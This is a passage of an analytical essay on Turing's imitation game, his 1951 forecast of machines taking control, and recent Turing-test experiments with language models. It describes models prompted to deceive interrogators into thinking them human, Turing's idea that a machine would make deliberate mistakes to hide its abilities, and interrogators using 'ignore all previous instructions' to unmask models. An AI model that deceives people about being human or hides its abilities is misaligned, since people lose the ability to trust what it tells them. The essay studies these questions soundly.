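# Alan Turing's imitation game and his 1951 warning that machines would take control

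## What is the imitation game, and what did Turing claim for it?

The imitation game is a test of machine intelligence that the English mathematician Alan Turing (1912–1954) proposed in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players and must say which is which. In the best-known version, which later writers named the Turing test, one player is a machine and the other a human. Turing wanted the game to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he called "too meaningless to deserve discussion". In two talks in 1951, he said that machines might come to think better than people, and that people should then expect them to take control.

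Turing was one of the founders of computing. In 1936, as Copeland recounts in *The Essential Turing* (2004), he described an abstract machine that follows a program of coded instructions held in its own memory, the principle on which modern computers run. During the Second World War he broke the German navy's Enigma cipher at Bletchley Park, the headquarters of British codebreaking. He joined the National Physical Laboratory in London in 1945 to design an electronic computer, and in 1948 he moved to the University of Manchester, whose engineers had just got the first electronic stored-program computer working. There he wrote *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) for the philosophy journal *Mind*. His friend Robin Gandy, a logician, regarded the paper more as propaganda than as a contribution to philosophy, and remembered Turing reading bits of it aloud, sometimes with a giggle.

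### How the game runs

Turing describes a game instead of defining "machine" and "think". He reasons that if ordinary usage fixed the meaning of those words, an opinion poll could settle whether machines think, which he considers absurd.

At first all the players are people. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit in one room, and an interrogator (C), of either sex, sits in another. The interrogator knows the witnesses only as X and Y, questions them by teleprinter so that their voices don't reveal who is who, and ends the game by saying which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly. If asked about the length of his hair, he may reply that it is shingled and that the longest strands are about nine inches long. The woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing thought that her best strategy was probably to tell the truth, though insisting that she is the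 woman doesn't help, because the man can type the same words.

Now a machine takes the man's place. Will the interrogator go wrong as often as before? That question, Turing says, replaces the original one.

The typed channel matters because it separates intellect from body. A machine should not be marked down for failing to shine in a beauty competition, and witnesses may boast of their strength or charm because the interrogator cannot ask for a demonstration. The interrogator can still ask about almost any subject. In Turing's specimen dialogue, the interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, and the witness declines, claiming no gift for poetry. Given a chess problem, the witness finds the mating move after fifteen seconds. Asked to add 34957 and 70764, the witness answers 105621 after about thirty seconds.

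The correct sum is 105721. The witness failed to carry from the tens to the hundreds, the kind of mistake a person makes. Turing does not comment on the error or say whether the witness is a person or a machine. Some pages later, he considers the objection that an interrogator could identify a machine because it would be too accurate at arithmetic. He replies that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose, "in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator".

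So the game rewards a machine for hiding its abilities, and one that shows its full skill at arithmetic will lose. Turing recognized that a machine might also fail because it thinks very differently from a person. He called this objection "a very strong one" and answered only that it need not trouble anyone if some machine does play the game well. Many writers have credited Turing with a definition of thinking, but Copeland rightly points out in his introduction to Turing's paper that Turing offered a criterion. Turing himself said on the radio in 1952, "I don't want to give a definition of thinking." Success in the game may be good evidence that a machine thinks, but failure shows very little.

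### One computer in place of all machines

Turing also had to define "machine". He wanted to allow every engineering technique, including methods so experimental that the builders cannot explain how their machine works, but to exclude "men born in the usual manner". These aims conflict because a biologist might one day grow a complete person from a single skin cell, which would be an impressive use of technique but would hardly count as building a thinking machine. He therefore admitted only digital computers to the game.

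Turing's argument that this seemingly drastic restriction matters little rests on a property called universality. What he calls a discrete-state machine moves in distinct clicks from one definite state to another. His example is a wheel with three positions that turns by a third of a circle every second unless a lever holds it still, with a lamp that lights in one of the positions. A small table describes the wheel completely by giving the next position for each combination of wheel and lever positions. A digital computer can store that table, look up the right row at each step and print what the lamp would do. Given enough storage and speed, the same computer can mimic any discrete-state machine when programmed with the right table, which makes it a universal machine.

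To learn whether any discrete-state machine could do well in the game, it is therefore enough to ask whether one particular digital computer, with adequate storage, sufficient speed and a suitable program, could play part A satisfactorily, "the part of B being taken by a man".

The argument has a gap, since the nervous system is not a discrete-state machine. A tiny difference in the size of a nerve impulse may make a large difference to what follows, and no table captures that exactly. Turing replied that the computer only has to satisfy the interrogator. A differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities, might give a slightly different value of π each time. A digital computer cannot predict which value will come next, but it can choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with sensible probabilities, and the interrogator could not then easily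 tell the two machines apart. The same may not be true of conversation, and the game is meant to find out whether a computer can give the right sort of answer there.

### A woman or a human being?

Turing's remark that a man takes part B has caused a long dispute. At the start of the paper, the machine replaces a man who is pretending to be a woman, so on a literal reading the machine must also pretend to be a woman, in competition with a real one. In the remark, which comes eight pages later, a man takes the real woman's place.

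In *Turing's two tests for intelligence*, Sterrett (2000) argues that Turing's paper contains two tests, which he presented as equivalent but which are not. In what she calls the Original Imitation Game Test, a man plays part A in some rounds and a machine plays it in others, always against a woman, and the experimenter compares how often the man wins with how often the machine does. In the Standard Turing Test, the interrogator compares a machine directly with a human and says which is which.

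Sterrett prefers the original version for its design. The man and the machine have the same task in it, because neither is a woman. Each must notice when a habitual answer would reveal this and invent a better one. The machine can also do better than the man. In an example from *The Genius of the 'Original Imitation Game' Test*, the man wins 1 per cent of his rounds and the machine wins 3 per cent. A shrewd interrogator lowers both scores and a gullible one raises both, so the interrogator's skill has little effect on the comparison. In the standard version, the human only has to be himself, and the result depends heavily on the interrogator.

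These are real advantages, but she overstates them. In the standard version, interrogators could still pick the machine as the human more than half the time, which would be one way of outdoing the human. The original version also doesn't completely cancel the interrogator's skill. An interrogator who knows that machines sometimes play can look for signs of a machine, which would help expose a machine but not a man. Turing does not say what the interrogator knows.

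Sterrett makes no claim about which test Turing had in mind, but says in a note that it is very plausible Turing used "man" to mean a human of either sex. The rest of Turing's paper supports the usual reading, in which the machine imitates a human being. Turing assumes that the machine's best strategy is to give the answers "that would naturally be given by a man". None of his sample questions concerns a person's sex. When he discusses telepathy, the two witnesses are a man and a computer. Copeland adds that Turing spoke in 1951 of imitating a brain, and in 1952 of a machine that has to "pretend to be a man". According to Copeland, the game between the man and the woman is there to provide the score that the machine has to match.

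### The criterion and the forecast

On that account, the criterion compares two error rates. Suppose interrogators name the wrong player in a fraction *p* of the games between a man and a woman. The machine plays satisfactorily if they also name the wrong player in a fraction *p* of its games. Turing gives no value for *p*, and nobody can know it without running the games.

The figure people usually remember comes from Turing's prediction that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers to play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. The machine would therefore have to win only 30 per cent of its games. An interrogator who tossed a coin would be right half the time. Copeland points out that some commentators have reported the prediction backwards, with computers fooling the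 interrogator 70 per cent of the time.

Turing never calls 30 per cent a pass mark, and a machine can fulfil his forecast without meeting his criterion. If men deceive interrogators in 40 per cent of games, a machine that does so in 30 per cent fulfils the forecast but fails the criterion, because it does worse than the men. It would meet both if the men succeeded in only 20 per cent.

Turing's prediction was for computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹. (Some online copies have lost the superscript and print "109".) Storage capacity is the base-two logarithm of the number of states a machine can be in, or the number of binary digits it can store. The three-position wheel has a capacity of about 1.6, and the Manchester computer had one of about 165,000. Turing's figure was some six thousand times larger than the Manchester computer's capacity, or 125 megabytes in modern units. He based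 it loosely on estimates of the brain's capacity, which ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He inclined to the lower end and thought that the higher kinds of thinking used only a small fraction of that capacity. For comparison, he noted that the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* came to 2 × 10⁹.

He expected engineers to supply the storage, but programming worried him more. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people would need the whole fifty years, provided they threw nothing away. He therefore preferred to build a child machine, a simple program that could learn, and teach it the rest.

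Turing also predicted that by the end of the century, usage and educated opinion would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. He presented both predictions as conjectures, and said that conjectures do no harm as long as nobody mistakes them for proved facts.

Within two years Turing named a much later date, in a BBC discussion called *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (1952), which was recorded on 10 January 1952 and broadcast on the 14th and again on the 23rd. The other speakers were Max Newman, the mathematician who had brought Turing to Manchester, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. Turing also changed the rules of the game. In the new version, a jury questions one witness at a time, sometimes a machine and sometimes a man, and the machine has to fool "a considerable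 proportion" of jurors who are not experts on machines. Copeland thinks the older version is fairer, because jurors determined not to be fooled start calling people machines. At one contest of the newer type in January 2000, the judges mistook humans for computers ten times and never mistook a computer for a human.

Newman said he would like to attend such a match and perhaps make up some of the questions, but supposed it was a long time off "if the machine is to stand any chance with no questions barred". Turing answered, "Oh yes, at least 100 years, I should say."

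The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, argues that this reply disproves the myth that Turing expected a machine to pass around the year 2000. Copeland goes further and takes it to mean that no machine before 2052 will deceive jurors as often as a man imitating a woman does, with no questions barred. Turing may have meant that, but his words don't establish it. Newman spoke of standing "any chance", which is less than parity, and the 1950 game barred no subjects either. The test may have seemed harder because Newman, who knew the Manchester machine well, was offering to write the questions; Turing's own rule would have kept him off the jury. Turing may also have grown more cautious, or have been agreeing with a friend on the radio. The exchange does show that in his seventy per cent forecast, Turing was not predicting when a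 machine could withstand any questioner.

### Two objections and Turing's replies

Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his beliefs, and he spent nearly half the paper on objections. He answered people who believed that only an immortal soul can think, people who found the prospect of thinking machines too dreadful to believe, and people who listed things no machine would ever do, such as fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream. He also answered Lady Lovelace's remark that a computer originates nothing, and the arguments from the continuity of the nervous system and from the lack of complete rules for human conduct. He even addressed an argument from extra-sensory perception, because he thought the statistical evidence for telepathy was overwhelming. The mathematical objection and the argument from consciousness need longer discussion.

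The mathematical objection starts from Turing's 1936 proof that any given computing machine, even one with unlimited storage and time, is unable to answer some questions. Kurt Gödel's theorem on statements that a logical system can neither prove nor disprove is closely related. Critics argue that the human mind has no such limits and therefore cannot be a machine. Turing stated the result without proof in 1950, but a short diagonal argument shows why something like it must hold.

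For any machine M that answers yes-or-no questions and always treats the same question in the same way, we can build a second machine, D, that contains M. When D receives the description of a machine X, it sends M the question "Will X answer 'Yes' when it receives its own description?" D then gives the opposite of M's answer, or no answer if M never answers. If D receives its own description, the question sent to M is whether D will answer "Yes".

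- If M says "Yes", D says "No", and M was wrong.
- If M says "No", D says "Yes", and M was wrong.
- If M never replies, neither does D. The true answer is "No", and M has failed to give it.

Anyone can build such a D for any M, so every question-answering machine fails on some question about a machine related to it.

Turing accepted the theorem but rejected the conclusion his critics drew from it. He replied that they had only asserted, "without any sort of proof", that the human intellect has no such limits. He added that people give wrong answers too often themselves to take much pride in a machine's mistake, and that catching one machine in an error is a victory over only that machine, since another may answer the same question correctly.

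Turing's reply holds up well, and a similar trap works on people. Suppose someone asks Alice, "Will Alice answer 'No' to this question?" She is wrong whether she says "Yes" or "No". If she stays silent, the true answer is "No", which any bystander can give but she cannot. A defender of the objection may say that Alice at least understands the trap. Even if she does, the defender would have to show that no machine could understand it, which the theorem does not prove. The objection has hardly any force in the game itself, because the interrogator would need a full description of the machine's program to write a question it could not answer correctly, and a human witness would do no better with a question that long. Still, Turing has only shifted the burden of proof, not shown that the mind is a machine.

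Jefferson had made the argument from consciousness in his Lister Oration, a lecture to the Royal College of Surgeons in June 1949. He said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet or compose a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had written it. The right words would not be enough, because they might come from "the chance fall of symbols".

Turing replied that, taken to its extreme, this demand means nobody may credit a machine with thought without being the machine and feeling its thoughts. For the same reason, nobody could credit another person with thought. Few people accept that result, and they follow instead what Turing called "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Teachers already use oral examinations, which are the imitation game with one witness removed, to find out whether a pupil understands something or has learnt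 it parrot-fashion. In an examination Turing imagined, the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line of the witness's sonnet, and the witness answers that it would not scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the witness objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner replies that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick would not mind the comparison, the witness doubts that the examiner is serious, since "a winter's day" means a typical one and not a special one like Christmas. Turing did not believe that Jefferson would call a machine that could keep this up "an easy contrivance".

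This is a strong challenge to the critic's consistency. Someone who accepts good answers as proof that a student understands needs a reason to reject them from a machine. But the critic can give one without accepting solipsism. Other people have brains and bodies like our own and learned their words in a similar way, which supports the belief that they feel something when they speak. A digital computer does not resemble us in these ways. Turing conceded that there is a mystery about consciousness, and claimed only that his own question could be answered without solving it.

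Turing also guessed that Jefferson would probably be willing to accept the game as a test. In the 1952 discussion, Jefferson still held that the emotional content of human thought sets people apart from machines. He did not see how a machine could refuse a program because it disliked it. Newman replied that if he wrote a routine that merely printed such a refusal, Jefferson would consider it a childish trick, but that it was hard to tell exactly what Jefferson wanted. Jefferson said he wanted the machine to reject the problem "because it offends it in some way".

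## Has a machine passed the game, and what would passing show?

Turing and Jefferson were arguing about a machine that nobody could yet build. The first well-known program to hold a typed conversation, Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, appeared in the 1960s and followed fixed rules, many of which turned the user's words back into questions. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest for chatbots, ran from 1991 to 2019, but no program won its silver medal, which required fooling half the judges. In 2014 the organisers of another contest announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Rigorous Turing Test* that the organisers had mistaken Turing's seventy per cent forecast for a pass mark.

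### Five minutes with two strangers

The best evidence that a machine has passed is Jones and Bergen's *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). Each interrogator typed to two witnesses, a person and a machine, in side-by-side windows and had up to five minutes to decide which was the person. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as human witness. The researchers recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and analysed 1,023 games. Half the games had eight messages or fewer.

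Three of the machines were large language models, which learn to produce text from enormous amounts of it. They were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta. In a basic prompt, the researchers told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. They also included recent news and local details, such as the students' course list. For some games they added a persona prompt, which described a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang.

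The fourth machine was ELIZA. If interrogators had guessed without paying attention, every machine would have won about half its games and appeared to succeed. ELIZA's low win rate rules out such guessing.

| Machine | Win rate, students | Win rate, Prolific | Win rate, both | Interrogators right, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 44% |
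| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic | 26% | 47% | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, basic | 28% | 42% | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o, basic | 17% | 25% | 21% | 79% |

Modern studies usually call it a pass when interrogators do no better than chance. Both models met that standard in both groups when given a persona. LLaMa's 45 per cent among the students is too close to half to count as a failure. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they chose the real people it played against, but its win rate was half as high with only the basic prompt.

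That weaker result is enough to fulfil Turing's forecast. A win rate of 36 per cent means that interrogators were right 64 per cent of the time, and Turing had predicted no more than 70. The forecast set a very low standard. Among the Prolific workers, ELIZA won 20 of its 73 games and would have met the forecast with two more wins.

Turing made his forecast for machines with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At 16 binary digits each, they take up about 6.5 × 10¹² binary digits, or about 6,500 times Turing's figure. He may still have been right about how much storage the game needs, since nobody built this model to be as small as possible.

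Five minutes is very little time to question two witnesses, so Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games, each lasting fifteen minutes, with 205 Prolific workers. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. With the persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games and LLaMa 56 per cent, while ELIZA won 17 per cent. LLaMa had won 65 per cent of its shorter games against Prolific workers. The extra time may have helped the workers a little, though a difference of that size could also be chance.

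Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing had imagined, in only 12 per cent. Questions about human experience were among the least useful, perhaps because the models' training text contains many descriptions of love or the feeling of wind on the face. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but few did so. Some who mistook ELIZA for a person said they had not expected an AI to be so rude.

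These answers help explain how a machine can seem more human than a person does. Interrogators compare each witness with their ideas of what people and machines are like, and a program can fit their idea of a person better than a real stranger does. The human witnesses also had no character to play. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

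### An experiment that came out the other way

Temtsin and colleagues at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand tried to follow Turing's 1950 instructions as closely as possible. They imposed no time limit and ran each of his two games 37 times. The interrogator was right in 36 games when a computer imitated a human, and in 16 when a man imitated a woman.

The second number is the score the machine has to match under Turing's criterion. In New Zealand the men won 21 of 37 games, or 57 per cent. The machine tested there, GPT-4-Turbo, won one game and failed badly. In San Diego's experiments, GPT-4.5 (73 per cent) and GPT-5 (59) would have met the 57 per cent standard, and LLaMa (56) would have just missed it. But with only 37 games, the men's true rate is uncertain, somewhere between 41 and 72 per cent, and the two teams tested different people under different conditions. To apply Turing's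 criterion properly, someone would have to run both games with the same pool of interrogators and a current model.

Temtsin and colleagues suspect that short time limits explain the earlier passes. Their interrogators took 14 minutes on average to judge the computer and 24 to judge the man. But the evidence is thin. The length of a game did not predict whether the interrogator judged correctly, and in the few games against the computer that ended within five minutes, the interrogator was always right. The models also passed in Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute games, which were slightly longer than the average New Zealand game against the computer.

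The choice of model and prompt is a more likely cause. GPT-4-Turbo is older than any of the models that passed. Its prompt asked for formal answers of up to two sentences with frequent grammatical errors, which is an unusual way for a student to chat. The New Zealand result is good evidence that this model with this prompt could not pass. GPT-5's results count against Temtsin and colleagues' view that the finding may also hold for other language models.

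### Weaker tests and a harder one

Many studies leave out part of Turing's game. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026), Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges, covering conversations, word associations, image captions and three visual tasks. In most of the tests, the judge saw a finished answer or conversation and could not ask questions. According to the study's preprint, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, judges who read conversations recognised human speakers as human 66 per cent of the time and machines as machines 47 per cent of the time. The average is about 57 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

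The test was too easy for this to count as a near-pass. BlenderBot, a chatbot older than ChatGPT, came across as human 67 per cent of the time when it talked to another machine, compared with 64 per cent for people talking to each other. When judges could question a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo themselves, they told the two apart every time. Zhang and colleagues then tried a LLaMA model with its safeguards disabled, and the judges began to make mistakes. Their earlier perfect score was probably due partly to GPT-3.5-Turbo's tendency to refuse awkward questions by saying that it was an AI.

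In November 2026, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues made the game harder in *Who are you?* by asking a language model to imitate one particular person. They gave it ten years of one author's private messages and let that author's friends and colleagues question it. In one version, the model and a friend both pretended to be the author, and interrogators preferred the model in 7 of 10 rounds. In another, the model played against the real author, and interrogators picked the author in 13 of 20 rounds.

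These numbers are too small to settle anything. Ten tosses of a fair coin split 7 to 3 or more unevenly about a third of the time, and twenty tosses split 13 to 7 or more unevenly about a quarter of the time. The rules also protected the impersonator by making players discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. This ruled out questions like what the interrogator had given the author for a birthday.

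### The bet for 2029

Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), in *Bet 1*, wagered $20,000 on whether a computer would pass a much longer version of the Turing test by 2029. Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, says that none will, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who writes about the future of computing, says that one will. The money goes to a foundation of the winner's choice.

The forecasting question *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* reproduces the bet's rules. Three judges each interview four candidates by text message: the computer and three people the judges do not know. Each interview lasts two hours, for a total of 24 hours. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median ranking for humanness must be at least as high as that of two of the three people. Each interview is 48 times as long as the two and a half minutes each witness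 would get if an interrogator divided five minutes equally between two witnesses.

The bet is still open. Kurzweil passed up an easy claim to victory in 2014. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he found Eugene Goostman lacking and expected a long run of dubious announcements. By September 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave him an 85 per cent chance of winning. The experiments so far do not settle the bet in his favour, because none of them comes close to two hours with each witness.

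### A machine that only looks things up

Some writers think the passes already answer Turing's larger question. A comment in *Nature* asks whether machines can show the flexible, general competence of human thought, and says the answer looks like "yes" (quoted in Conffab's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, 2026). Bergen is more cautious, saying of the test in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, "Increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness."

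The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that a machine could pass without any intelligence. Suppose programmers write down every possible conversation up to a certain length in which one side always replies sensibly, and store the list in a machine. Whenever the interrogator types something, the machine finds a conversation that begins with the words exchanged so far and prints the next line. It would pass any test up to that length just by looking up its replies. Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, and that any intelligence its answers showed belonged to the programmers.

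The list would have to be very long. Five hundred characters is less than two full-length messages in the San Diego game, but with 30 symbols on the keyboard, there are 30⁵⁰⁰ texts of that length, or about 10⁷³⁸. The observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Leaving out the gibberish would still leave about 2⁵⁰⁰ texts, or 10¹⁵⁰, if English carries about one binary digit of information per letter, as Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated.

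Block could reply that the size doesn't matter, because the machine only has to be conceivable to show that intelligence cannot simply *be* the ability to converse. His argument succeeds against that definition. But Turing offered a criterion, and a criterion can be good evidence even if some impossible machine would meet it without being intelligent. No machine that anyone can build has room for the list. LLaMa, with 6.5 × 10¹² binary digits, certainly doesn't, so it has to work out replies to conversations it has never stored.

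This rules out the pure lookup table, but simpler methods remain possible. Five minutes of small talk covers a small, familiar part of all possible conversation, and a program could handle much of it with stock phrases. Two hours with a determined judge would be much harder. The length of the test and the skill of the interrogator therefore affect how much a pass shows, as well as how hard it is to achieve.

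### Symbols without understanding

John Searle's objection would stand even if the machine worked out every reply afresh. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagines himself, knowing no Chinese, in a closed room with baskets of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he uses the rules to choose which characters to pass back, going only by their shapes. His answers read like a native speaker's, so the room passes the test, but he still doesn't understand Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

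The best-known reply to Searle is that the man in the room is only one part of a system, and if anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system of man, rules and characters. A single nerve cell is likewise only part of a brain, and nobody expects it to understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

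But this answer assumes what it needs to prove. When asked in English what the Chinese conversation was about, the man has no idea, but the reply to the same question in Chinese is correct and relevant. Defenders of the system say that the man's head now holds two sets of abilities that have no access to each other, and that his ignorance is evidence about only one of them. Neither side can show whether the abilities behind the Chinese replies amount to understanding.

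Searle's argument does show that right answers alone don't prove understanding. But it offers no better test, since by design a room that understood would give the same answers as one that didn't. Searle held that brains understand because of their particular causal powers, but he could not say which powers those were. Turing's reply to Jefferson still applies, because people ordinarily judge one another's understanding largely by what they say.

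### The wrong goal

Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford, two AI researchers, were more interested in how trying to pass the game affects the field than in what passing would prove. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), they argued that passing for human is not a sensible aim for AI. In a 1998 *Scientific American* article, they noted that inventors achieved flight after they stopped trying to copy birds, and that nobody judges an aeroplane by whether it could pass for one. A useful machine should do things people can't, but doing them in the game would reveal that it is a machine.

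The recent experiments support them. GPT-4.5's win rate rose from 36 to 73 per cent when researchers gave it a persona to imitate, although its knowledge and ability to reason were the same. In Jones and Bergen's games, a witness's lack of knowledge was one of the most reliable grounds for calling it human. Zhang and colleagues found almost no link between how well a model imitated people and how well it did on standard measures of performance. Training models only to win this game would train them to hide their knowledge.

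A defender of Turing can answer that he was asking what would count as good evidence of thought, not telling engineers to build impostors, and that he conceded a thinking machine might fail. The game also has an advantage over a fixed list of exam questions, which a model may have seen in training, because the interrogator can follow up any answer. Jones and Bergen add that tricks of style alone cannot explain a pass, since the machine has to seem more human than a real person about half the time. This defence is only partly convincing, because ELIZA won almost a quarter of its games with no knowledge at all, and most interrogators never asked the searching questions that would give the game its advantage. The defence is much stronger for a game with expert interrogators and plenty of time.

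### Counterfeit people

The philosopher Daniel Dennett was worried about machines that pass, whether or not they think. In *The Problem with Counterfeit People*, a 2023 essay in *The Atlantic*, he compared them to forged banknotes. Forgery harms even people who never handle a fake, because they can no longer trust the real thing. Dennett wanted the law to punish those who make counterfeit people or pass them off as real, and he wanted technical marks that would reveal the fakes, like the hidden patterns that stop photocopiers from copying money.

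The game is an excellent test for this worry because the machine has to deceive the interrogator. "The Turing test is a game about lying for the models," Jones told UC San Diego, adding that they seem to be very good at it. Objections about lookup tables and Chinese characters make no difference to someone who sends money to a stranger online and later learns that the stranger was a machine.

Experience doesn't seem to protect people much from being fooled. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots reliably made people better interrogators. Software may do better for a while. A simple classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained on single sentences was right about two times in three, more often than people who had read the whole conversation, but it did slightly worse than them on machines that weren't in its training data. Every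 interrogator in the San Diego games also knew that one of the two witnesses was a machine, a warning that people rarely get online.

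## Why did Turing expect learning machines to take control?

To pass for human, a machine only has to converse about as well as a person, but in his two talks of 1951 Turing considered machines that would think better than people. He believed that engineers would create them by building something simple and teaching it. The kind of teaching he had in mind helps explain why he thought people might lose control of them.

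### Pleasure, pain and the child machine

In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory, Turing worked out how a machine might learn. He thought of a baby's brain as an unorganized machine, with parts connected more or less at random until training organizes them. Some of his designs were networks of simple two-state units, a little like nerve cells. In another, the P-type machine, the trainer has two signals, pleasure and pain.

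The P-type machine begins with an incomplete table of instructions. When the table has no entry for a situation, the machine chooses an action at random and enters it provisionally. A pleasure signal makes provisional entries permanent, while a pain signal erases them, and the machine must then choose at random again. In a passage that Copeland quotes, Turing wrote that pleasure has "a tendency to fix the character" of the machine, while pain disrupts it.

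This is slow if the signals are rare. Suppose the machine has to fill ten blanks before the trainer reacts, with four possible actions for each, and the trainer rewards only a perfect run. Random guessing will succeed about once in a million attempts. Turing tried teaching a machine a simple operation, and said in the 1952 radio discussion that it had needed a very great deal of intervention.

By 1950 Turing had a broader plan. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets, and hoped that so little mechanism would be easy to program. The experimenter would build a child machine, teach it, see how well it learnt, and then try another. Turing compared this process to evolution. The machine's structure corresponds to the hereditary material, changes in the structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped the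 process would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who traces a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that will fix it, instead of waiting for a lucky mutation.

Turing thought that teaching required more than rewards and punishments. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, he argued, the pupil receives no more information than the total number of rewards and punishments. He gave the example of a child learning the poem "Casabianca" by a game of Twenty Questions in which every "no" is a blow. Picking one letter out of 26 takes log₂ 26, or about 4.7, yes-or-no answers, so 1,000 letters take about 4,700. Even if the child asks the best possible questions, about half the answers will be "no", so the child will receive some 2,350 blows. A child who knows English can guess many letters from the ones before, but would still need about 1,000 answers, based on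 Shannon's estimate of one binary digit per letter.

Turing therefore added what he called "unemotional" channels, through which the teacher could give orders in a symbolic language. In his example, the teacher says "Do your homework now", and the machine stores the fact that the teacher said this. If it has also stored the statement that everything the teacher says is true, it can infer the order. The machine is built to carry out any order it classes as well established.

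Obedience in this example depends on what the machine believes about its teacher. Turing also observed that learnt processes never produce completely certain results, because if they did, the machine could not unlearn them. He was explaining why a taught machine would make humanlike mistakes and did not apply the point to obedience, but a machine that has learnt to trust its teacher can presumably unlearn that trust.

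### The schoolmaster and the mechanic

Turing described a fuller design in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, which Copeland dates to about 1951. He gave it as a talk on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme made in Manchester in which a panel discussed a guest's talk. The regular panel included Newman and Peter Hilton, a mathematician who had worked with Turing and Newman at Bletchley Park. Turing's mother first published the text, with some errors, in her 1959 biography of him, five years after his death.

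The machine in this talk has a typewriter keyboard but no hands or feet, and spends most of its time on chess, Go and possibly bridge. Its memory is a chronological list of everything it has said or heard and every move it has made. It also has "indexes of experiences". One might show when each word came up, and another might list patterns of pieces on parts of a Go board.

When the machine has to choose, it looks up features of the present situation in its indexes, finds what it did in similar situations and checks how that turned out. If the evidence conflicts, a crude rule such as a majority vote will do at first. For example, if a Go position resembles five earlier ones, and attacking worked in three of them and failed in two, the machine attacks. Late in its education, it would investigate how it chooses and might find a much better rule. By then its memory would include parts of its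 earlier states, so it could "remember what its thoughts had been".

A schoolmaster tells the machine whether an outcome is good or bad by pressing a pleasure key or a pain key. The machine also comes to treat other things as desirable or undesirable because they have regularly accompanied either key. For example, it might learn to find the schoolmaster's anger so ominous that he no longer has to "apply the cane".

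Turing also wanted a tape of random 0s and 1s to settle some of the machine's choices. An experimenter could steer the machine by faking, say, ten of the digits. About one ordinary machine in 1,024, or 2¹⁰, would make the same ten choices by luck and develop at least as far. Turing had argued for randomness in 1950 with the puzzle of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The puzzle is a poor example because its only answer is 81. Counting up from 51 finds it on the 31st try, while guessing at random takes about 150 tries on average. But Turing thought that a learning machine could satisfy its teacher in very many ways, and guessing works much better when there are many right answers.

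The schoolmaster may not know in detail how the machine works. The mechanic who built it may repair it, or return it to an earlier state and ask the schoolmaster to repeat the lessons, but he may not teach. Turing wanted this division to prevent cheating. A mechanic who also taught could choose experiences that merely built a structure he had planned, which Turing considered almost as bad as hiding a man inside. He did not intend to follow the rule during the experimental stages.

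### Orders and their consequences

Turing had already written in 1950 that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. People who teach a machine have to give up the clear picture of its state at every moment that they would want when using it for calculation.

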